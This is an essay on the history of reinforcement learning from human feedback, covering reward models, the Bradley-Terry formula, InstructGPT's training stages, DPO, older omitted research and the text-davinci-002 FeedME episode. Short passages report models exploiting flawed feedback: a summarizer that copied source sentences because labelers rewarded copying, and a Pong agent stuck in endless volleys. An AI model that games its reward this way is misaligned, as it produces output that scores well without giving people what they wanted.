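# How histories built around ChatGPT shape the study of learning from human feedback

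## Preference learning, ChatGPT and the history usually told

Preference learning trains a system on human judgements about which behaviour is better, rather than on a hand-written objective. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a function learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that the function scores highly.

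The usual history of RLHF is short and begins with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips looked better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then used the method to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a much wider range of tasks to produce InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Later that year, OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT and described its training as RLHF "using the same methods as InstructGPT".

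### Policy, reward and reward model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system observes a situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect higher rewards in future. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a thermostat as the example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, but after many trials it turns the heater on when the room is cold.

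A thermostat's reward is easy to write down. Christiano and colleagues gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as harder cases, because the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and simple formulas often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Paying a person to watch the robot and give the reward instead would be too expensive, because the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So they had people judge a small sample of behaviour and used those judgments to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour. The reward model then scored the rest.

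In their experiments, three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and updated its policy to earn more predicted reward. The software picked pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to contractors. It also kept refitting the reward model to all the answers so far. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and the runs with real people used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

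### The three steps of InstructGPT

A language model roughly fits this scheme. The situation is the prompt, the policy is the language model, and the action is a whole answer. Each episode ends after one answer, and the next prompt does not depend on that answer, which is why Lambert calls the practice very distinct from traditional reinforcement learning.

Ouyang and colleagues first hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, or examples of the desired answers, and built a training set covering about 13,000 prompts. They then trained GPT-3 further to reproduce these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, so that it responded to instructions instead of merely continuing the text.

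For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine outputs by quality. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four outputs give six and nine give 36. The team replaced the fine-tuned model's last layer so that it produced a single number, and trained this reward model to predict which output of a pair the contractors preferred. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in one pass through the data because the same output appeared in many pairs. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

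The last step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model answered, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. The score had a penalty attached. For each answer, the training maximized

score from the reward model − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model ÷ its probability under the fine-tuned model)

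where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was after supervised fine-tuning, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the answer loses 2.3β points. Stiennon and colleagues, who had used the same term, gave two reasons for it. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training. In the main version of InstructGPT the team also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, to limit losses on standard language benchmarks.

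For ChatGPT, OpenAI changed the data more than the method. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. They then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reward modelling and PPO.

### From comparisons to numbers

Nobody observes a reward; people only make choices. A reward model therefore needs a rule that connects the two, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

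P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the chance depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

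Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the loss is about 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so a choice the model rated as less likely changes the model more.

Comparisons alone don't determine the zero point of a reward function. In their mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note that many reward functions fit the same data equally well until someone fixes the reward of one reference option. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

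The formula also accounts for human inconsistency. Two people who independently judge a pair with a gap of 1, each following the formula, agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which would imply a gap of about 1.6 if all pairs were equally far apart, though they surely are not. Under the plain formula, mistakes vanish as the gap grows, which is unrealistic for tired raters. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

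The mathematics used in preference learning originated outside machine learning. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo documented the Bradley-Terry formula in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Other researchers used models from the same family to study judgements about sensory stimuli and choices between means of urban transport.

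### Other feedback as evidence about the same goal

A comparison records which output the evaluator preferred, but not by how much or why, and it is made after the behaviour is over. Other lines of research, or threads, use different forms of feedback.

In interactive shaping, a person trains an agent by signaling approval or disapproval while it acts. In TAMER, an early system of this kind, the agent learned a reward model from people's live scores of its actions.

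A system can copy demonstrations or infer a goal from them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal that best explains the observed behaviour, which the system can then pursue in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

Critique is feedback that describes in words what is wrong with an output or how to improve it. A writer who reads "The summary leaves out the date" knows what to fix, which they wouldn't know if they were told only that another summary was preferred.

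These look like different subjects, and researchers have mostly treated them so. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common reading: whatever form the feedback takes, the person has picked one option out of a set, and has picked it more or less sensibly given what they want. In the simple case, where each option corresponds to one definite behaviour, the formula is

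P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) ÷ [sum of exp(β · r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C]

C is the set of options, c is the one the person chose, and r is the hidden reward the system is trying to learn. The grounding function, ψ, translates an option into a behaviour, since rewards are assigned to behaviours, not to words or button presses. β (unrelated to the penalty in InstructGPT) measures how reliably people choose what is best by their own standards.

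When C contains two options and β is 1, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, C contains everything the person could have done. If there are four possible answers, worth 2, 1, 0 and 0, the demonstrator produces the best one 61% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. At β = 0, the demonstrator chooses at random and produces the best answer 25% of the time, so the demonstration carries no information about the goal.

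In their example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person compares two paths, one over the rug and one around it, and prefers the second. This rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the value of the destination, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also shows that reaching the destination must be worth something, because the demonstrator could have gone elsewhere.

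Approval and disapproval are harder to interpret as choices. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, so they don't treat "+1" and "−1" as rewards in themselves. They read approval as a choice of what the robot did, and disapproval as a choice of what the person had expected it to do. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" becomes a choice of all the paths that stay off the rug. They don't discuss critiques, but a complaint that a summary lacks a date would be interpreted the same way, as a choice of the summaries that include the date.

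Once every kind of feedback has a probability of this sort, a system can combine the signals by multiplying their probabilities, provided the signals are independent given the goal. If a comparison is three times as likely when the user wants brevity as when the user wants detail, and a demonstration is four times as likely, together they favour brevity by twelve to one. A system can use the same arithmetic to choose which kind of feedback to request next. In the small environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request early on, and comparisons were the most informative later. InstructGPT also uses demonstrations first and comparisons later, but its first step copies the demonstrations without inferring a goal from them.

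*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the formula to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) extends it from single choices to partial orderings. But this common notation is still far from a working method, mainly because the set C is often hard to specify or too large to use. A comparison shows both options, but with a demonstration the system has to guess what else the person might have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward, and they concede that the formalism will not suit every type of feedback. For a language model, C would hold every possible answer to a prompt, which is far too many to sum over.

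Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAVRL* that reward-rational choice does not by itself give a method that scales. They built an approximate method that trains a single reward model on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, and it beat models that learned from one type alone. Their tests used simulated feedback on standard control problems, so the result shows that the signals complement each other when the simulated person behaves as the model assumes. It does not show how much a contractor's hour is worth when spent on each kind of feedback, which depends on cost, fatigue and error. The formula accounts for these only through β.

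### Success-centered history

In 2020, then, a survey of the field could list comparisons as one of nine existing kinds of feedback, which is what Jeon and colleagues did. An account of the same field that starts from ChatGPT and works backwards will give comparisons most of the room. An account of that second kind is a success-centered history: it selects and orders past work by its contribution to one later success. The label describes a principle of selection and accuses nobody of anything. (It overlaps with what historians call Whig history, but carries less of a charge.)

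Lambert openly describes his historical chapter as "intentionally focused on recent work that led to ChatGPT" and sends readers who want more to surveys. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a shorter history. Its introduction to RLHF credits a 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models for the method and InstructGPT for the evidence that it helps. That is a reasonable choice for a few lines in a book on statistics. A writer with only a page has to leave nearly everything out, and it is sensible to keep the work that led to what readers use.

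Which earlier work a history includes also depends on when it is written. Lambert reports that RLHF is now only one part of the later training of language models, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A historian explaining the success of today's reasoning models would choose different earlier work.

A complaint about success-centered histories can contain three separate claims, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for the others.

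The omission claim is that the standard accounts leave out whole lines of research, or mention them only as steps toward RLHF. We can settle whether this is true by reading those accounts.

The influence claim is that the way people tell the history affects which problems and methods researchers, laboratories and funders pursue. This causal claim is much harder to establish than omission. Showing that a history omits some work does not prove it, since researchers may get their ideas from surveys, colleagues or available software and never act on a textbook's opening chapter. A history could also influence readers without leaving anything out, by presenting all but one thread as dead ends.

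The merit claim is that some of the neglected threads deserve new work. Whether this is true depends on how well the methods perform and what they cost, not on what textbooks contain. Histories might have led researchers to ignore a method that would have failed anyway. A method might also be well remembered but neglected because it was once too expensive, and deserve new work now that it is cheap.

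The 2017 paper shows why merit needs to be examined separately. Christiano and colleagues gave technical reasons for their choices, and they were good reasons for simulated robots. Direct human reward would have taken too much human time, because the agents need thousands of hours of practice. Learning from demonstrations does not apply directly where people cannot easily demonstrate the behaviour, as with a robot that has many joints and a body unlike ours. The objection to demonstrations is weaker for text, where contractors wrote thousands of them five years later. It is less clear whether the objection to direct human reward is also weaker for text, because a language model still practises on far more answers than anyone could read.

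## What papers, textbooks and encyclopedias keep and leave out

Research papers describe earlier work and list their references, so anyone can check whether the standard accounts omit whole lines of research. The 2017 paper is the natural starting point because most later histories begin with it, and its account of earlier work covers the period they might leave out.

### What the 2017 paper credited to others

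Christiano and colleagues acknowledged "a long line of work" on reinforcement learning from human ratings and rankings, citing ten papers from 2011 to 2016. Their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Akrour's team had worked on small problems, such as continuous control with four degrees of freedom, where they could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had written by hand. Christiano and colleagues worked on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games for which nobody had written features, so they needed different reward models and learning algorithms.

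Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of a second or two, whereas Akrour's team had asked about whole runs of behaviour. By their estimate, this gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. Their way of asking closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had tested their method only on simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear whether that method would work with real people.

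Their objection to interactive shaping was again the cost of human time. In systems such as COACH, by James MacGlashan and colleagues, the agent learns only during episodes in which a trainer is giving feedback, so a trainer would have to be present for all of its practice. At the team's assumed wage of about $7 an hour, five hours of comparisons cost $36, while a thousand hours of live training would cost around $7,200.

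This objection is weaker against TAMER, which also learns a reward model. Christiano and colleagues remarked only that its creators, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, "consider much simpler settings" in which an agent can learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly. That is a fair description of the tasks Knox and Stone had tested TAMER on, but it doesn't show how well TAMER would do on harder ones.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper in its introduction and presents inverse reinforcement learning as the way to get a reward function when demonstrations are available. It adds that its own work "could also be seen" as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a human and a robot play a game whose goal is to maximize the human's reward. In the paper's version, the human can only state a preference.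 This connection is looser than the one to Akrour, whose approach the paper says it follows.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes its main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and to much more complex behaviour than in earlier work.

### How the credits shrank

In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They acknowledged "a long history" of learning reward models from people through interaction, but gave no examples from before 2017. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues described the work on simulated agents in one sentence as "a related line of research", citing the 2017 paper and a follow-up from 2018. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues cited the same two papers for the statement that RLHF was "originally developed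 for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", although the 2017 paper had scaled up an existing approach.

Later papers moved the starting point again. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described the first RLHF assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Its related work section opens with InstructGPT and LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, both from 2022, and it doesn't cite the 2017 paper. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) does cite it, but takes the standard RLHF procedure from Ziegler and colleagues.

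The table shows what happened to five of the sources credited in the 2017 paper: Knox and Stone (TAMER), MacGlashan (COACH), Akrour, Wilson, and Ng and Russell. It also lists some other earlier work in each paper.

| Paper | Of the five older sources | The 2017 paper | Other earlier work in the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | All five | – | Interactive design and evolution with human preferences |
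| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | None | Yes | Human feedback for translation and dialogue |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | None | Yes | Ranking of search results, from 1989 on |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | None | Yes | Human feedback for dialogue, translation and other text tasks |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | None | No | LaMDA and InstructGPT |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | None | Yes | Preference learning outside language, from 2012 on |

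The result is uniform, but it somewhat overstates the gap, because a reference list can cover a line of research by citing other papers in it. Rafailov and colleagues don't cite Akrour or Wilson, but they have a paragraph on preference learning outside language. It covers duelling bandits, where a system learns from which of two actions someone preferred instead of from a reward, and preference-based reinforcement learning, the field in which Akrour and Wilson worked. None of the five later lists has an obvious substitute for the missing work on interactive shaping. For inverse reinforcement learning, the closest substitute appears in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues cite the common framework of Jeon, Milli and Dragan, which also covers demonstrations.

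A determined reader can also find the older work by following references. InstructGPT cites the 2017 paper, which cites TAMER, so a reader can reach TAMER in two steps from InstructGPT and in three from the Anthropic paper. We can't learn from the texts how many people follow these references, or whether doing so would change their research.

### What took the place of the older work

As the older names disappeared, new ones appeared, nearly all from work on language. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to learning to rank, a field that trains systems to order search results by relevance, using people's explicit ratings or clicks. One paper they cite for this is from 1989, twenty years before Knox and Stone's paper on TAMER. This history goes back at least as far as the one in the 2017 paper, but it draws on different earlier work.

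The same paragraph lists six areas in which researchers had used human feedback as a reward: dialogue, translation, semantic parsing (turning sentences into formal queries), story generation, review generation and evidence extraction. Ouyang and colleagues list the same six areas in the same order, with the same nine papers, but omit the sentence on learning to rank. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano worked on both papers, so most likely somebody updated the existing paragraph. This matters for the omission claim because an update can drop a method's direct predecessor as easily as its rival, and the next version will probably leave out whatever the last one did.

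One of those nine papers also shows a loss that checking reference lists would miss. Ziegler and colleagues had cited a 2019 dialogue system by Braden Hancock and colleagues to show that reinforcement learning is not the only way to use continuing human feedback. Hancock's team asked people what the system should have said instead, then trained it on those replies with ordinary supervised learning. Papers from 2020 and 2022 still cite this work, but they list it among those that used human feedback "as a reward", so a reader would no longer learn that it used a different method. One misclassified paper is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it is what we would expect if writers sort earlier work by its resemblance to their own.

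### Alternatives that the RLHF papers proposed

The people who built RLHF considered alternatives to comparisons. In the open questions section of the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal". They suggested that contractors could instead improve the model's answers by editing them, or write critiques of them, and called the design of interfaces for such feedback an interesting problem in human-computer interaction. In the same section, they wrote that other algorithms might do better than reinforcement learning with the same data. One of their suggestions was to imitate a subset of the answers that contractors had compared.

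Similar proposals had appeared in both earlier language papers. Stiennon and colleagues suggested collecting demonstrations, edits, and explanations of why a person preferred one summary to another. They also admitted that, because of the cost, they had not collected an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so they couldn't say how well supervised training on those would have done.

Ziegler and colleagues had the most specific reason for wanting something other than comparisons, which had worked poorly for them. Their best summarization model copied 98% of its sentences from the source for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Their labelers nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The team suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copying, which is quick to spot and a rough sign of accuracy. The task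 was also hard for careful people. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four summaries, they agreed only about 60% of the time (chance would give 25%), since one summary might be inaccurate and another incomplete.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) proposed asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. Two people who disagree about the worst flaw may each accept that the other has found a real one, which makes the labels easier to check. RLHF researchers were already arguing for critique three years before InstructGPT.

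Stiennon and colleagues quoted the mismatch that Ziegler's team had reported and solved it another way. They kept the comparisons but took more care with the labelers, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular individual feedback. In a test on one set of summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. After that, there was less need for a new kind of feedback. This would be a good reason to leave verbal descriptions for later, though Stiennon and colleagues don't say it was theirs.

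Later summaries of InstructGPT leave out these proposals. A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai and colleagues compared it with their own work. They noted its use of comparisons, its supervised first stage, its lack of training for harmlessness and the size of its reward models, but not the doubts about comparisons expressed in the paper. They named collecting feedback, preference modelling and RLHF as "the only essential steps" of such work. They did mention one alternative, the absolute ratings and supervised learning that LaMDA's developers had used. Rafailov and colleagues cite InstructGPT as an example of the standard procedure.

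We shouldn't conclude too much when a summary leaves out a paper's suggestions for future work. Few summaries include them, and a reader who wants them can open the paper.

It is more telling which suggestion became famous. The InstructGPT authors had questioned both the kind of feedback and the algorithm, and direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, replaced only the algorithm. It relies on a fact about the penalized score that RLHF maximizes. For the best possible policy under that score, the reward of an answer equals

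β × log(probability of the answer under the trained model ÷ its probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so the last term cancels for two answers to the same prompt. The language model's own probabilities can then serve as a reward model, and training adjusts them to predict people's choices. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, the gap is log 4, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. If people usually chose B, training would lower A's probability and raise B's.

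DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but keeps the comparison data, the Bradley-Terry model and the penalty. In the team's own test on Reddit summaries, people preferred the DPO model's output to that of a PPO-trained model 58% of the time. The team says that relative judgements are "often easier to collect than expert demonstrations", and that later work turned to them for this reason. That may well be true, but it does not replace the equal-effort test that Stiennon and colleagues had been unable to run.

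### Ordinary explanations for the omissions

Every team had at least one member who knew part of the older literature, so ignorance doesn't explain why it was left out. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the 2017 paper, which cites all five older sources, and the 2019 paper, which cites none. Christiano and Amodei also worked on the 2020 paper, Christiano and Jan Leike on InstructGPT, and Amodei and Brown on the Anthropic paper. Chelsea Finn, one of the inventors of DPO, had published a method for deep inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. The reasons for the omissions are harder to establish, because reference lists don't include them. But Amodei and Brown left even their own 2017 paper out of the Anthropic paper, so we should be slow to suspect anything worse than habit.

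Lack of space explains why the accounts are short, but not what they include. Stiennon and colleagues found room among their 73 references for four papers on ranking search results. Ouyang and colleagues give long paragraphs to the harms of language models and ways of reducing them. These are sensible priorities for a paper on a commercial language model.

Relevance to language explains more. The newly cited work was about text, and a researcher who wants to train a summarizer has more use for a paper on translation than for one on a simple control task. But researchers also kept citing the 2017 paper, whose robots and Atari games are as far from text as TAMER's tasks, because they were using its method. They were judging relevance to a particular method, and by that test a different way of learning from people will always look less relevant.

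The meaning of the name also changed. The 2017 paper's title uses the phrase "human preferences", and Ziegler and colleagues mostly write of "reward learning". By 2022, "reinforcement learning from human feedback" named a specific technique, and Ouyang and colleagues applied the name retroactively to the 2017 paper. If RLHF means fitting a deep reward model to comparisons and then training a policy on it, their remark that it was first developed for robots and Atari is close to correct. But the name literally covers any reinforcement learning that uses human feedback, including COACH and TAMER, and in that sense the remark is wrong by at least eight years. A newcomer who learns the broad name along with this history has no way to tell that the history covers only the narrow sense.

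Finally, researchers dropped some ideas for good technical reasons, which they explained in their papers. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 before settling on choices among four outputs. Reliable labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and everyone's scores drifted during training as people got used to the model's changing output. This drift would also be a problem for anyone who trains a model on live scores.

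The timing of feedback is a clearer case, because the finding that faded came from RLHF research itself. Christiano and colleagues had concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training. When they used only early feedback on the game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up endless identical volleys. Ziegler and colleagues confirmed that continuing feedback helped with summaries. For Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained that way 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on judgements of the original model's output. They still advised against continuing feedback, because a bug in any one part stopped the whole system and bad labels might already be in the reward model by the time they identified a careless labeler.

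Ziegler and colleagues found it inconvenient to collect feedback continuously during training and recommended collecting it in large batches, which Stiennon and colleagues then did. Rafailov and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset. Bai and colleagues instead collected new feedback and updated their models about once a week, and found that this improved their assistant. The weekly schedule let a team keep collecting feedback as the model changed, without the difficulty of doing so continuously.

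### Textbooks, surveys and Wikipedia

Most people don't learn the history of a method from related-work sections. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT accurately introduced RLHF to a general audience as an existing technique. The Wikipedia article on RLHF acknowledges earlier attempts to learn from human feedback and describes most of them as narrow. This summarizes a comparison in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which lists the particular tasks on which others had tested their methods. "Narrow" can mean that the methods had been tested only on those tasks, or that they would have failed on anything larger, which nobody had shown. The 2017 paper gives no reason to think that TAMER in particular would have failed.

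The historical chapter of Lambert's textbook focuses on ChatGPT but names both TAMER and COACH, so histories of this kind don't always leave out interactive shaping. However, the chapter treats it as an early stage of RLHF, which gives readers little reason to see it as a separate approach with its own strengths. Surveys keep more of the older work because their purpose is coverage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents RLHF as building on preference-based reinforcement learning, and it places the work of Akrour and Wilson before the language models. The survey shows that the older work on comparisons was easy to find a year after ChatGPT.

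*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) is the history that goes back furthest. It starts in 1662 with the *Port-Royal Logic*, which argued that a good decision must weigh the probability of an outcome as well as its value. It continues through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures, Frank Ramsey's work on probability, the psychology of reward in animals, and the mathematics of optimal control. It aims to identify the assumptions RLHF has inherited, such as that any preference can be quantified and measured, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. Both were safer in control engineering, where a reward might measure the energy a machine uses, than in conversation, where the reward model has to reduce many people's wishes to one number. The paper also cites economists who doubted that preferences can be measured, because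 people have preferences about their own preferences, and others who doubted that preferences exist at all.

This is not a success-centered history, because it draws on the past for reasons to distrust the method. But a longer history does not necessarily include more methods. Lambert and colleagues define RLHF broadly, as a set of techniques for training models on human feedback without having to design a complex reward function. However, the only early work they cite in their overview of RLHF is the 2017 paper and a survey from the same year that Akrour co-wrote.

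They observe that inverse reinforcement learning receives "little mention" in writing on RLHF, although inferring a reward function from behaviour is closely related to training a reward model. They mainly attribute this to "the engineering path by which a stable approach to performing RLHF emerged", and call for more investment in scaling inverse methods to open-ended conversation.

They make claims about what was left out, why it was left out, and what researchers should do next. The reference lists support the first claim, at least for the five later papers in the table. The second is plausible because each team built on a procedure that its predecessors had already made to work, and cited accordingly. They base the third on the close relation between the two problems, which makes the comparison worth running but doesn't tell us which method would work better.

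## Which technique made the deployed models work

The standard history is built from the papers that led to RLHF, on the assumption that RLHF made InstructGPT and ChatGPT work. But OpenAI first trained both models on demonstrations, so how much credit RLHF deserves depends on how well they already worked after that training.

### What each stage added to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare their models' answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time over the same-sized GPT-3. They preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, which help GPT-3 follow instructions better.

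Those two figures measure the whole procedure. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised fine-tuned model 73% of the time, which shows the effect of the reinforcement learning. They ranked the models, from worst to best, as GPT-3, GPT-3 with examples, the supervised model, and InstructGPT. The team calls each step a significant improvement but gives a percentage only for the last one.

So reinforcement learning did add something, and the margin is large. It is harder to say how much of the 73% comes from the algorithm, because the stages also used different prompts:

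| Training stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The test prompts came from customers. The supervised model was trained on fewer than 1,500 customer prompts and InstructGPT on more than 31,000, so some of InstructGPT's advantage may come from this extra exposure. Ouyang and colleagues don't report a supervised model trained on demonstrations for all those prompts, which would have taken contractors a lot of time to write. A smaller bias favours the supervised model, because they used the reward model to choose its best version, so it also benefited a little from comparisons.

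The choice of demonstrations mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. Against the model trained on 13,000 contractor demonstrations, the FLAN version won 30% of the time and the T0 version 27%. InstructGPT beat the demonstration-trained model by roughly the same margin as that model beat these two. The team attributes the weaker results of FLAN and T0 to academic collections favouring tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

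Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used only about 0.1% as much computation as GPT-3's original training, and reinforcement learning used about 1.6%. OpenAI suggested in its announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If that is right, several methods might unlock them. The model that OpenAI's customers used for much of 2022 is a good test of this.

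### The case of text-davinci-002

OpenAI began offering customers an instruction-following model in January 2021, a year before the InstructGPT paper. It trained that first version on demonstrations alone, then used customers' prompts to it as training data for later models. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default for customers and that the "core technique" for training them was RLHF. A footnote added that the deployed models used "a similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI would describe in a forthcoming publication.

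Many researchers concluded that text-davinci-002, the model in this series that they used most, was an RLHF model, so they could attribute its odd behaviour to RLHF. On 8 November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published a post about this behaviour, originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse here means a drastic bias towards particular answers. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, and it often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next word. Asked for a random number up to 100, the original GPT-3 spread its guesses fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

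Conjecture's post, now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), opens with the correction that, according to "multiple credible sources", text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. Its writer had talked for months with dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. RLHF had seemed a natural cause because a model that imitates text should reproduce the variety in that text, while a model that maximizes a score may settle on whatever scores best.

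OpenAI gave its own account in an index of its models for researchers. Readers of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a separate post about the correction, soon linked to the index. According to the index, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. OpenAI called this method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". The first model listed as trained with PPO was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

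The observations about text-davinci-002 were still valid after the correction, but RLHF could no longer explain them. Conjecture still thought RLHF caused mode collapse, so the lesson was that at least one other method could cause it too. That isn't very surprising in hindsight, since training only on top-rated answers also narrows what a model learns to imitate. The comparison with GPT-3 was also flawed. According to the index, OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model, so the two differed in more than their fine-tuning.

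In February 2025, users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether OpenAI had lied. One accused the company of misleading its readers for most of 2022 and asked whether anyone had read the January documents correctly. Another replied that OpenAI had told no explicit lie, but that its documents were easy to misread and the company did little to correct the mistake, although individual researchers did. The footnote supports the second view. In it, OpenAI disclosed that the methods differed, but the page above named RLHF as the core technique, and "slightly different" is an odd way to describe leaving out the reinforcement learning.

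OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on demonstrations and selected outputs, and the model followed instructions well enough that specialists mistook it for a product of RLHF. Their mistake is evidence about which technique deserves credit. Ouyang and colleagues had listed imitating a subset of the compared answers among the ideas that might work better than reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was already selling a model trained in much the same way. An important weakness in this evidence is that OpenAI drew the top-rated outputs from its whole range of models, some of which may have been trained with RLHF. If so, text-davinci-002 had learned from RLHF indirectly.

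Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares text-davinci-002 with its PPO-trained successor. When the prompt included four examples, the older model classified 250 restaurant and shop reviews slightly more accurately (91.6% against 87.2%). Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's, and about equal to the older model's accuracy with examples. The newer model also wrote much better rhyming verse, but it was wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, against 23 for text-davinci-002.

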